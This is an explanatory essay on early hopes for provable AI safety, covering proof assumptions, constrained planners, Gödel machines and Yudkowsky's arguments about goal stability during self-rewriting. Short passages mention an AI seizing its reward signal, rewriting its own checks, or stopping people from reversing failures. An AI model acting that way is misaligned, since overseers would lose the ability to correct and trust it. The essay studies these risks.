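# Hopes for provable safety in AI alignment before 2023

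## What a proof of safety says and what it assumes

Provable safety is the idea that designers could prove mathematically, before switching on an advanced AI system, that it will stay within stated limits. The idea follows the example of two older fields, cryptography and formal verification. Cryptographers have published security proofs for encryption schemes since the 1970s. Formal verification means proving, usually with a machine checking each step, that a model of a program or chip meets a precise specification. From the 1990s to 2022, several groups tried to apply these methods to AI, including academic researchers on automated planning, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, and verification specialists in universities and industry. A common motive was that testing covers only the situations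 somebody thought to try, and a very capable system may meet its first dangerous situation after release, when nobody can undo the mistake.

### The parts of a proof

A safety proof needs a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. It also needs a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its environment, including the hardware, the physics and the people around it. The derivation is the chain of logical steps from the model to the specification. Someone then has to claim that the real system, in its real surroundings, behaves as the model does, and no derivation can establish that.

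The security researchers Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain in *BP* that a proof is a deductive argument about a formal model, whereas claims about the security of a deployed system are empirical claims that observation can refute. Their example is the "row-hammer" attack, in which an attacker changes a cell of computer memory without writing to it. Many proofs about software assume that only a write to a cell can change it. A successful attack leaves such a proof valid but shows that the chip does not match the model.

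People call the conclusion of a safety theorem a guarantee, and the word is fair as long as the theorem's conditions travel with it.

### A worked example

Take a heater in a water tank, with a temperature sensor and a controller that acts once per step. Write T for the true temperature and R for the sensor's reading. The model has these assumptions:

- While the power is on, T rises by at most 2 degrees per step.
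- While the power is off, T does not rise.
- R differs from T by at most 1 degree.
- T starts below 76.

The controller's only rule is to cut the power whenever R is 75 or more. The specification is that T stays below 78 at every step.

The proof uses induction, which means showing that the specification holds at the start and that each step preserves it. It holds at the start because the initial temperature is below 76, and therefore below 78. Suppose that T is below 78 at some step. If R is 75 or more, the controller cuts the power and T does not rise, so it is still below 78 at the next step. If R is below 75, then T is below 76, because the sensor errs by at most 1 degree. One step of heating adds at most 2 degrees, so T is still below 78 at the next step. The specification therefore holds at every step.

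In the derivation, the limit of 78 is the cut-off of 75, plus 1 for sensor error, plus 2 for one step of heating. If the sensor could err by 3 degrees, the same argument would give a limit of 80.

If the sensor sticks at 70 degrees, the controller never cuts the power, and water at 75 degrees can reach 77 after one step and 79 after two. The theorem is still true, but it covers only heaters whose sensors err by at most 1 degree, so it no longer applies to this one. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem. An engineer could add a second sensor, cut the power when either one reads 75 or more, and prove the same limit on the weaker assumption that at least one of the two is accurate to within 1 degree. The new theorem would no longer apply if both sensors stuck.

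The specification can be at fault too. A heater that never comes on satisfies this one perfectly.

Assumptions also differ in what anyone can do about them, and Murray and van Oorschot sort them on that basis. The operator can enforce some of them, such as by replacing the sensor every year. Others concern what an attacker can do, such as holding an ice pack against the sensor. The rest are hypotheses about how the world works, which the operator can check but not control. Enforcing an assumption may mean giving up a useful feature. For example, seL4, a small operating system kernel, has been proved to keep information from leaking between programs, but the proofs hold only if its users disable interrupts, the usual way for devices to signal that they need attention.

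### Proof compared with testing

An engineer might test the heater by running it for an hour from each of twenty starting temperatures, which would cover only those twenty runs. The proof covers every starting temperature below 76 and every pattern of sensor error up to 1 degree, which no number of tests could do. But the tests use the real heater and sensor, so a long enough test might catch the sensor sticking, while a proof about the model could not.

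Murray and van Oorschot point out that testing also rests on an assumption. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It gives assurance only if the program, once in use, never reaches a state that the fuzzing missed, and a program of any real size is almost certain to reach one. A proof replaces this assumption with others that people can examine one by one. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4, as saying in 2009 that its proof took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and left the remaining parts for people to worry about.

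A recent experiment applied the two methods to the same program. Ten AI agents had written a data compression library in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and had proved that decompressing any compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how another AI agent then fuzzed the library. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs. One was in the part that reads archive files, which the proofs didn't cover. A 156-byte file that declared an enormous size made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that every Lean proof assumes to be correct.

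### The lesson from "provable security"

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, used the history of cryptography to warn against expecting too much of proofs about AI. His article, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, begins with an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that an attacker could break the scheme only by factoring a very large number. Cryptographers called such schemes "provably secure", and Muehlhauser gave several reasons to distrust the phrase.

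The proof is a reduction. It shows that an efficient method for breaking the code would yield an efficient method for factoring. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so Rabin's theorem assumes it, just as the theorem about the heater assumes that the sensor is accurate.

The formal requirements may also leave out things an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break Rabin's scheme much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of the RSA encryption system by studying the error messages it returned. Other attackers have measured a computer's power consumption or radiation, which security proofs usually ignore.

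The seL4 team ran into this problem despite taking more care than most. In November 2012 it finished a proof that the kernel could stop unwanted flows of information between programs. The proof took about three and a half person-years. The team warned in its paper that if somebody moved seL4 to a new processor with extra storage that the kernel failed to clear, the proof might still hold although information could leak through that storage. Murray and van Oorschot report that within a month Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor for which the team had done the proof. The model had left out part of the processor's state because the kernel never used it. The project now publishes its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*, with the caution that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

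Specifications go wrong in much simpler settings. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) followed another group's published method to have a language model write short programs for a proof checker. On one set of simple problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% included no condition on what the program should return, so the checker had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. A condition may also be too weak. If a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes. The team's own method ties every proof to a separate specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed tests that the model had not seen.

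Muehlhauser's remaining reason was that proofs can contain mistakes. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof was found to contain an error that nobody had noticed. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* lists many such cases from mathematics. Its author has the impression, based on anecdotes, that flawed proofs more often have true conclusions than false ones. Even a low rate of false conclusions matters when a proof is meant to rule out a catastrophe. If one accepted theorem in a thousand were false, a proof alone could not justify putting the risk at one in a million.

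Machine checking removes most of this danger, but not all of it. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could make the kernel, the core that checks every proof, accept any theorem. The developers fixed the bug in July 2026. By then, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, had passed both Lean and a slightly outdated version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Such cases are rare. The seL4 developers advise readers who worry about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, since those are much more likely to cause trouble. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two engineers at a verification company, likewise find in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to specifying and modelling.

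Muehlhauser concluded that no system can be provably secure or provably safe in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that the specification captures everything that matters or that the proof is free of error. He thought the same was true of "Friendly AI", MIRI's term for an advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity. He expected its specification to be even harder to write, because that takes philosophy, which he thought people were notoriously bad at. He still wanted proofs, alongside testing, because they would give designers more confidence than they could otherwise have. The proofs might cover only the top layer of control in an AI. But he also put MIRI's message more strongly, saying that a system its designers had proved correct might work, and that one they had not proved correct definitely would not. His article supports the first claim at length but gives no argument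 for the second.

### Agents, goals and learning

Proofs about AI often concern agents. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. The heater's controller is a very simple agent that takes in a single number and chooses between two actions. A program that plays chess or runs a warehouse is also an agent.

A goal is a condition that an agent acts to bring about, such as warm water or checkmate. An outcome either meets the goal or does not, which is too crude a test when the agent has to weigh several things against one another or take risks.

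A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better ones. In the standard theory, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability given that action. Suppose that heating leads to a comfortable room (utility 10) with probability 0.9 and to a fire (utility −100) with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 9 − 10 = −1. If leaving the heating off means a cold room with utility 0, the agent leaves it off. If the probability of a fire were 0.01, heating would have an expected utility of 8.9 and the agent would switch it on. So an agent that follows this rule flawlessly can still cause a disaster if its probabilities are wrong or its utilities omit something that people care about. Such a mismatch with reality is called misspecification.

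In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know at the start which actions are good. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to collect more reward over time. Designers choose the reward and the learning procedure, and training produces the policy. For example, a water heater might earn a point for every step at which its sensor reads between 68 and 74. If the sensor sticks at 70, the heater keeps earning full reward while the water boils.

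Learning also makes proofs harder. The designers of the simple heater could reason about the one rule they had written. The rule a learning agent ends up with depends on its experience, and in modern systems that rule is a large neural network. Verifying such networks has become its own research field.

### Proofs about programs, ideal agents and the world

The least ambitious kind of safety proof concerns a program. For the heater, it would show that the controller's code sends the "off" signal whenever its input is 75 or more. Such proofs used to take experts years for larger programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company, working with Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test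 Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs built on those libraries, and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for any input under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. They do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs.

Other proofs concern an ideal agent that exists only as a mathematical definition. Researchers define how the agent forms beliefs and chooses actions, then prove what it would do, such as whether it would let people switch it off or keep its goals when it could change them. The agent may need unlimited computing power, as does AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect learner. To be reassured by a proof that the ideal agent is safe, one has to assume that a real machine would resemble it in the relevant way. A proof that a design fails can be useful under a weaker assumption, because a faster computer will not fix a design that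 fails even with unlimited computing power.

The most ambitious proofs would concern outcomes in the world, for instance that a system will never cause a large number of deaths. Such a proof needs a model that contains everything through which the system could do harm. The British research agency ARIA expressed hope for such proofs in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (November 2023), which proposes modelling the physical and social conditions for human flourishing and basing provable safety on those models. A commenter on the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* doubts that proofs about programs lead to proofs of this kind. The commenter's reason is that proving software secure means showing that attackers cannot make it misbehave, while proving it harmless would first require knowing all the ways its actions might damage anything else and writing them into the proof.

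Readers can easily mistake a promise of one kind of proof for a promise of another. Muehlhauser reported that people often accused his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI. Muehlhauser thought that if Yudkowsky had used the phrase, he had probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would increase confidence in it, and not proofs about its behaviour in the physical world.

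## A planner that refuses to break stated constraints: Weld and Etzioni, 1994

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, University of Washington computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) designed a program that checks every action for forbidden changes before adding it to a plan. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which a robot's first law forbids it to harm people and overrides its duty to obey orders. Weld and Etzioni worried, for example, that a construction robot might fill a pothole as instructed but leave the steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway, or that a "softbot", a software agent that issues computer commands, might free disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

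### Classical planning

Classical planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at some moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Every other fact stays the same.

A planner of the kind Weld and Etzioni used picks a part of the goal that is not yet true and looks for an action that would make it true. It adds that action to the plan and makes the action's preconditions new subgoals. If it can't complete the plan this way, it goes back and tries another action.

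Suppose the goal is to bring disk use below 90%. The goal covers only disk use, so an ordinary planner has no reason to delete a temporary file rather than somebody's thesis.

### Two kinds of constraint

Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint to this framework. A dont-disturb constraint states a condition that the agent must never make false, even if the user's goal then goes unmet. Their example protects files that have no backup:

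dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file))

The variable f stands for any file name. For each file, the constraint protects the condition that the file is on tape or still exists on the disk. The agent may therefore delete a file only if it has a backup on tape.

To state the condition exactly, write C for the sentence inside the brackets. Let W₀ describe the world at the start, and let Wⱼ describe it after the j-th action of the plan. Write Cθ for what C becomes when particular names replace its variables, such as paper.tex for f. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every replacement θ:

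if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left implies the sentence on the right. Whatever met the condition at the start must still meet it after every action, so a violation counts even if the agent later repairs it. But the agent doesn't have to fix violations that existed before it started. Weld and Etzioni imagine a constraint that protects the files of a user named Gore from other readers. If everyone can already read one of Gore's files when the agent starts, the agent can leave it that way, but it must not expose any others.

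No set of dont-disturb constraints can contradict itself, because each constraint refers back to the starting state and a plan with no actions leaves that state unchanged. If constraints instead required a condition to be true outright, a user could ask for something impossible without noticing, and Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can detect every such contradiction. Dont-disturb constraints may still rule out every plan that reaches the goal, in which case the agent should refuse the request.

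A restore constraint has to hold only when the plan finishes, and it doesn't apply if it conflicts with the user's goal. Formally, if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then either Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or the goal implies that Cθ is false. For example, restore(compressed(f)) requires the agent to recompress any file it uncompressed along the way. An agent searching old mail could uncompress the files, read them and compress them again. A dont-disturb constraint on the same condition would forbid uncompressing them at all.

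### The disk-cleaning example

Suppose the softbot has to reduce disk use and its planner considers *rm paper.tex*, the Unix command that deletes the file paper.tex. Before adding the action, the planner uses a function called *violation* to work out when each of the action's effects would break each dont-disturb constraint. If no effect would ever break a constraint, the planner can add the action.

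Here the effect is that paper.tex no longer exists on the disk. This breaks the constraint if paper.tex is not on tape, so the function returns that condition. The planner then has four possible repairs:

- It can disavow the effect if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex existed at the start.
- It can confront an effect that occurs only in some circumstances by making sure that those circumstances don't arise. For example, if a copy command overwrites a file only when the new name is already in use, the planner can free the name first. This fails too, because *rm* deletes the file in all circumstances.
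- It can evade the violation by making false the condition that the function returned, which here means getting paper.tex onto tape.
- It can refuse to add the action and look for another way to free space.

If the planner evades the violation, having paper.tex on tape becomes a new subgoal. The planner adds an action that archives the file before deleting it, so the constraint holds after both steps. If there is no tape drive, the planner has to leave paper.tex alone and find the space elsewhere.

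Weld and Etzioni do not prove that the four repairs enforce their definition, and the disavow rule, as they word it, leaves a gap. Suppose a file starts out on tape but not on disk, and the user wants the tape wiped and disk space freed. The planner can evade the first violation by copying the file to disk before wiping the tape. It then considers deleting the disk copy. The effect of deleting it is that the file is not on disk, which was also true at the start, so the rule allows the deletion and the last copy is lost. The definition forbids this outcome, because the file satisfied the constraint at the start and no longer does. The planner could close the gap by disavowing an effect only if the constraint was already false for that file at the start.

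The planner deals with restore constraints after it has found a safe plan. It uses the same function to find what each action has disturbed, then adds goals to undo it. If it cannot achieve one of these goals, it drops it and tries the next, so cleanup is not guaranteed. The planner may also have chosen an action that leaves a permanent mess when another would have left none, and it doesn't go back to change that choice. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they studied, partly, they thought, because most actions in kitchens and file systems are easy to reverse.

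### The cost of the test and the alternatives

Each use of the violation function takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of the action's effects and c is the number of elementary conditions in the constraint. An action with five effects and a constraint with four conditions would need about twenty comparisons. The total planning time is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, and it may never stop.

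Weld and Etzioni considered a more thorough method, in which designers would write the constraints in a general temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true at different times. The agent would then have to prove that each action was harmless before taking it. They called this elegant but computationally intractable. Existing planners that accepted goals about periods of time seemed to them too inefficient.

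Weld and Etzioni also decided against utility functions. An agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas theirs can stop at the first one that reaches the goal and satisfies the constraints. This limits what users can express. They cannot, for example, tell the agent to use as little of some resource as possible. Weld and Etzioni considered adding a constraint for this, but finding the plan that uses the least could again mean examining all of them.

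Later researchers found faster ways to plan under one simple kind of rule, a condition that must stay false throughout the plan. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) describe planners that learn during the search which states lead unavoidably to a forbidden one. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than discarding forbidden states as they came up.

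### What the guarantee assumes

Even with the disavow rule corrected, the guarantee would be about the planner's description of the world. Weld and Etzioni list the assumptions they make about that description, and the disk-cleaning example shows what happens when each one fails:

- The agent has complete and correct information about the starting state. If its records show paper.tex as already on tape but the tape is blank, the planner sees no need to archive the file and deletes the only copy.
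- Actions are deterministic, with completely predictable effects. If the tape is full and the archive command fails without an error message, the deletion goes ahead anyway.
- The agent is the only cause of change. If a colleague reuses the tape just after the agent has archived the file, the deletion destroys the last copy.
- Each action happens as a single, indivisible step. If the author saves a new chapter while the archive command is still running, the copy on tape may be incomplete.
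- The description of each action lists everything it changes. If deleting paper.tex also deletes its figures, and the description leaves this out, the planner never tests whether the figures have a backup.

In every case the plan is still safe in the model, just as the theorem about the heater stays true when its sensor sticks. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open question was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

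The planner also protects only what somebody has thought to list. Weld and Etzioni did not claim that their constraints were the right way to represent harm. Asimov's law also forbids a robot from letting people come to harm through inaction, and Weld and Etzioni saw no easy way to add this. An agent that tried to prevent other people's mistakes might spend all its time looking for danger instead of working, and they expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

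Some later planners try to avoid harms that nobody listed. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), count any change not specified in the goal as a side effect. They look for plans that cause few side effects, or that leave other agents able to reach their goals. In one of their examples, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and a beaver and a raccoon cannot cross the oil. Driving straight there puts three of the animals' possible goals out of reach, while cleaning up some of the oil puts only one out of reach. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, weigh the number of changes a plan makes against the work it takes, because a less disruptive plan may take more work.

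These methods still need a model that can represent the harm. If the truck's model cannot represent oil, the planner cannot count the oil as a side effect. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), expect incomplete goals to become more common when planners learn their models from data, because the people who set the goals may not know what the model contains. They also think a learned model with a large vocabulary could help a planner detect side effects its users did not foresee.

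### Gordon's agents that change their plans

If an agent keeps learning after its plan has been checked, a later change may invalidate the check. Diana Gordon, at the Naval Research Laboratory, worked on this problem in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011, first published in 2000). She called agents "Asimovian" if they could check reasonably quickly whether the properties their users require still hold after each adaptation.

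Gordon represented plans as finite-state automata. Such a plan has a fixed set of states, moves between them depending on the actions agents take, and can run forever. A program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach to determine whether the plan has a required property.

Gordon's main example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. The far rover collects samples and passes them to the second rover, which carries them to the lander. One required property is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Another is that whenever the far rover makes a delivery, the lander eventually receives something. Each plan has only two or three states, but Gordon thought most readers couldn't tell by eye whether the combined plan had these properties. Her model checker confirmed that it did.

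Suppose the lander's transmitter then breaks, and the lander deletes "transmit" from the actions its plan allows. Gordon proved that nobody needs to verify the plan again. A plan permits a certain set of action sequences, and it has a property if every sequence in the set has it. Deleting a transition, or narrowing the conditions for taking it, can only remove sequences from the set, so those that remain have all passed the earlier check. This holds for any property expressible in her temporal logic, and also when several agents change their own plans independently. A plan that permits nothing has every property trivially, so the learner must check separately that the plan is still useful after the deletions.

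Adding a transition, or widening the conditions for taking one, may introduce sequences that the model checker has never examined. In the simplest case, the new transition permits the forbidden action. An agent can also move a condition from one transition to another. With a single plan, some of these moves can never introduce a forbidden action, but they can create an endless loop in which a required response never occurs.

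For the riskier changes, Gordon wrote checks that examine only what the change could affect. She tested them on randomly generated plans for three agents with 45 states each, which gave a combined table of about a million entries. In one set of tests, she widened a condition and then checked properties like the one about deliveries. A full check took about 48 minutes on average, while her fastest check took six millionths of a second. She proved that this fastest check never passes a change that breaks the property, but false alarms made up half of its results on the 45-state plans and a third on the 25-state plans. Gordon was not very worried about this, because the agent could try many other changes in the time one full check takes.

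Gordon's method does not cover plans that involve chance or properties with deadlines, and it too assumes that the model matches the real machines. She left to others most of the work of turning Asimov's law into properties that a program can test, such as never deleting a user's file.

The theorem about deletions also requires a plan made of explicit transitions. Training a neural network changes many numbers at once, and showing that a change has only removed behaviours is rarely simple. Gordon's design keeps the model checker fixed, but a self-rewriting machine could change it.

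## Machines that rewrite themselves only after a proof: Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky, 2001–2008

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, described a computer that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. Schmidhuber wanted a general problem solver that could improve itself without human help, and safety was not his subject. In the same years, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the institute now called MIRI, reached a related idea because he worried that an AI might lose its original goals while rewriting itself.

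### How a Gödel machine works

The machine runs for a limited number of time steps, T. Its first program has two parts. One part interacts with the world and can use any existing method, such as reinforcement learning. The other part searches for proofs. The machine's utility at time t is typically the total reward it can expect during the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E is the expected value given the present state of the machine and its environment. Designers can substitute any other utility function they can write formally, such as one that considers only the worst case.

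The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it may use without proving them. They describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the initial program, including the proof searcher itself
- the reward for each kind of input, and the cost of each action and computation
- what the designers know about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions
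- the utility function
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability

In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory, which only outside input can change, are both 1.

The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. These can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has just observed in its own memory, so no invalid step can get in. They can also propose a replacement for the machine's software. The machine adopts the replacement only if the proof ends with what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

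u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

On the left, the machine switches to the new program at t₁, while on the right, it keeps its current software, which continues to act and search for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If the check finishes too late, the machine does not switch. Otherwise it waits until t₁ has passed and then runs the new program, which may replace all the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

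The proof only has to show which of the two utilities is larger. For example, a rewrite might double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take almost no time to carry out. Schmidhuber thought it could be easy to prove such a rewrite worthwhile without calculating either utility.

Finding the proof may take far too long. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the search time, and longer programs get much less. If a program with share P needs f steps to write the proof, the search takes roughly f/P steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal in order, because 1/P stays the same however hard the problem is. But with 16 possible instructions, a program of only ten instructions has a share of about one in a trillion, so finding it could take around a trillion times as long as running it. He hoped the machine would find rewrites that made its searcher much faster.

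### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the new program has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. This follows almost directly from the target theorem, because the option of not switching includes every rewrite the searcher might find later.

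Suppose the searcher has found a program with an expected utility of 110. If continuing the search would bring 115, after allowing for the time it takes, the target theorem is false and the machine should keep looking. If continuing would bring only 109, the machine may switch once it has a proof. The rewrite counts as globally optimal even if there is a program worth 200 that the searcher would never reach or whose value it could never prove, because the comparison covers only what this machine would otherwise have done.

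To prove that a rewrite would be an improvement, the machine has to reason about its own later proofs and those of its successors. MIRI researchers later found a logical obstacle to trusting a successor of equal logical strength. Schmidhuber discussed a different limit, based on Gödel's result that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Because of this limit, the machine must ignore some useful rewrites even if it has unlimited computing power. In some environments it can never prove that any rewrite is useful, so it keeps running its initial program. Schmidhuber replied that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. That seems too quick, because people often adopt improvements after a successful trial, without a proof.

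### What the theorem leaves to the axioms and the utility function

Axioms can be false even if they do not contradict one another. For example, a row-hammer attack falsifies the hardware axiom that only a write can change a memory cell, and the machine may then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber accepted that all physical hardware makes errors, and he suggested a version of the machine that would attach probabilities to its theorems.

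The utility function can also be wrong from the start. The machine may change it only after proving that the change is better by the current function, and this rule protects good and bad utility functions equally well. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine would get the most reward by repeating one action forever. It might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If the machine could take control of its reward signal, it might also prove that doing so would increase its reward. The learning heater with the stuck sensor similarly received full reward while the water boiled. The theorem holds for any utility function that someone can write formally, including one that gives no weight to people.

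### Yudkowsky's case for proof

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described design features for a benevolent AI. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, the book deals with how to build a goal system and leaves open which goals to put in it.

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky listed what a Friendly AI would need. One requirement was an invariant, something about the goal system that stays the same however often the AI rewrites itself. He called preserving it "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He thought the hard part was designing an invariant that would not wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make humans smile, for instance, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He did not think that proof alone would make an AI safe. His list of ways to cause extinction includes an AI that improves itself by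 nearly certain deduction and keeps its invariant, but whose programmers have misunderstood what that invariant does.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006; published as a book chapter in 2008), Yudkowsky explained why he wanted something like proof. He addressed the objection that a powerful AI could always rewrite its code to escape any constraint. He replied that being able to change one's goals is different from wanting to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die.

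The AI might still change its goals by mistake, and Yudkowsky looked to chip design for a way to prevent this. The makers of a chip with 155 million transistors cannot issue a patch after selling it, so they prove the design correct. Engineers choose the intermediate results to aim for, a theorem prover fills in the formal steps between them, and a simple program checks every step. The number of possible proofs grows too fast for the prover to work alone, and people make mistakes in long proofs. As one possibility, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine the human and machine abilities when it changed its own code, and so remain "knowably stable in its goals". He cited Schmidhuber for a related notion but did not develop the idea further.

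The comparison with chip design supports Yudkowsky's claim about reliability better than his claim about goals. A machine can check a proof of ten billion steps almost as dependably as one of ten, apart from rare faults in the checker. But chip designers can also specify exactly what it means to multiply two numbers correctly, and Yudkowsky had no comparable formula for keeping the same goals.

### How small risks add up

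The clearest statement of the argument came in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post that introduced a draft paper on research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The post argues that a self-modifying AI should not run an independent risk of catastrophe each time it rewrites itself.

Suppose that every rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, regardless of how earlier rewrites went. Over 1,000 rewrites, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, each rewrite could have a failure chance of at most about one in 100,000. To establish that by testing, with 95% confidence, an engineer would have to run about 300,000 independent trials of each rewrite without a failure.

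Suppose instead that the AI proves every rewrite safe from the same axioms, and that there is a 1% chance one of them is false. As long as every proof is valid, the risk of an unsafe rewrite is at most 1%, whether the AI rewrites itself once or a thousand times. A false axiom could make many rewrites unsafe at once, but repetition does not increase the chance that it is false. This advantage shrinks if the axioms have to change. An AI that moves to new hardware, for example, needs new axioms about that hardware, and each one adds a risk of error.

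The figure of 63% also depends on the failures being independent. If a single flaw in the tests caused all of them, either every rewrite would fail or none would, and the risk of at least one failure might be only 0.1%. Successive versions of a program share much of their code and usually go through the same tests, so the true figure is probably between the two. Engineers can also undo many failures by restoring an earlier version. The argument is strongest for failures that nobody notices in time, or that the AI would prevent people from reversing.

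The risk per rewrite doesn't have to stay constant either. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the total chance of error. With a limit of 5%, the k-th test may wrongly accept a rewrite with probability at most 5%/[k(k + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, about 0.8% for the second, and less each time after that. The sum never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are, and the bound doesn't require the tests to be independent. Later rewrites need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. For a rewrite that raises the average score by 5 percentage points, the paper's formula gives about 9,500 trials for a 90% chance of passing the first test, and about 25,000 for the thousandth.

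This weakens the claim that testing must fail in the long run. But the method limits the chance of accepting a rewrite that does not improve the average score, and a rewrite can raise the average while making a rare disaster more likely. The 2013 post gives a similar reason for not relying on average test results when a rewrite could affect how the AI represents its goals. Wu and colleagues also do not let the system alter its own verifier, a restriction Schmidhuber's machine does not have.

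Without such statistical care, the error rate can be far above 0.1%. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) studied language-model agents that revise the software around their models. When the agents accepted every update that scored higher on a set of validation tasks, 45.59% of the accepted updates were not real improvements. A statistical test reduced this to 2.78%. The errors were small losses of performance on question-answering and programming tasks, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a rewrite would corrupt an AI's goals.

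### Can anyone state that a goal stays the same?

In a Gödel machine the utility function is an explicit formula, so designers could require every new program to keep it unchanged. That may not be enough, because the specification would also have to cover how the program represents the world. Suppose a water heater's code keeps the temperature reading below 78 degrees Celsius, and a rewrite converts the sensor's output to Fahrenheit. The line about 78 has not changed, but the heater now keeps the water below 78 degrees Fahrenheit, which is only tepid.

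A trained neural network usually has no separate formula to preserve. Its goals depend on a very large number of learned parameters, and nobody knows how to write a formal condition on them that means "the same goal". The 2013 post describes the general problem as unsolved even for agents with explicit goals, if they reason with probabilities or have limited computing power. It calls Schmidhuber's criterion for switching programs "underspecified". By then the requirement that Yudkowsky had called relatively straightforward in 2004 had become a research problem of its own.

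### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that rewrites its own code and relies on benchmark tests instead of a proof. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, even an extra tool for running tests may confuse a programming agent rather than help it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

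Their system starts with one programming agent, which consists of Python code around an existing language model. The agent can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system:

1. picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring
2. has the parent study records of its own test runs, propose a new feature and write it into a copy of its code
3. tests the new agent on programming tasks, with more tasks for the more promising agents
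4. adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code

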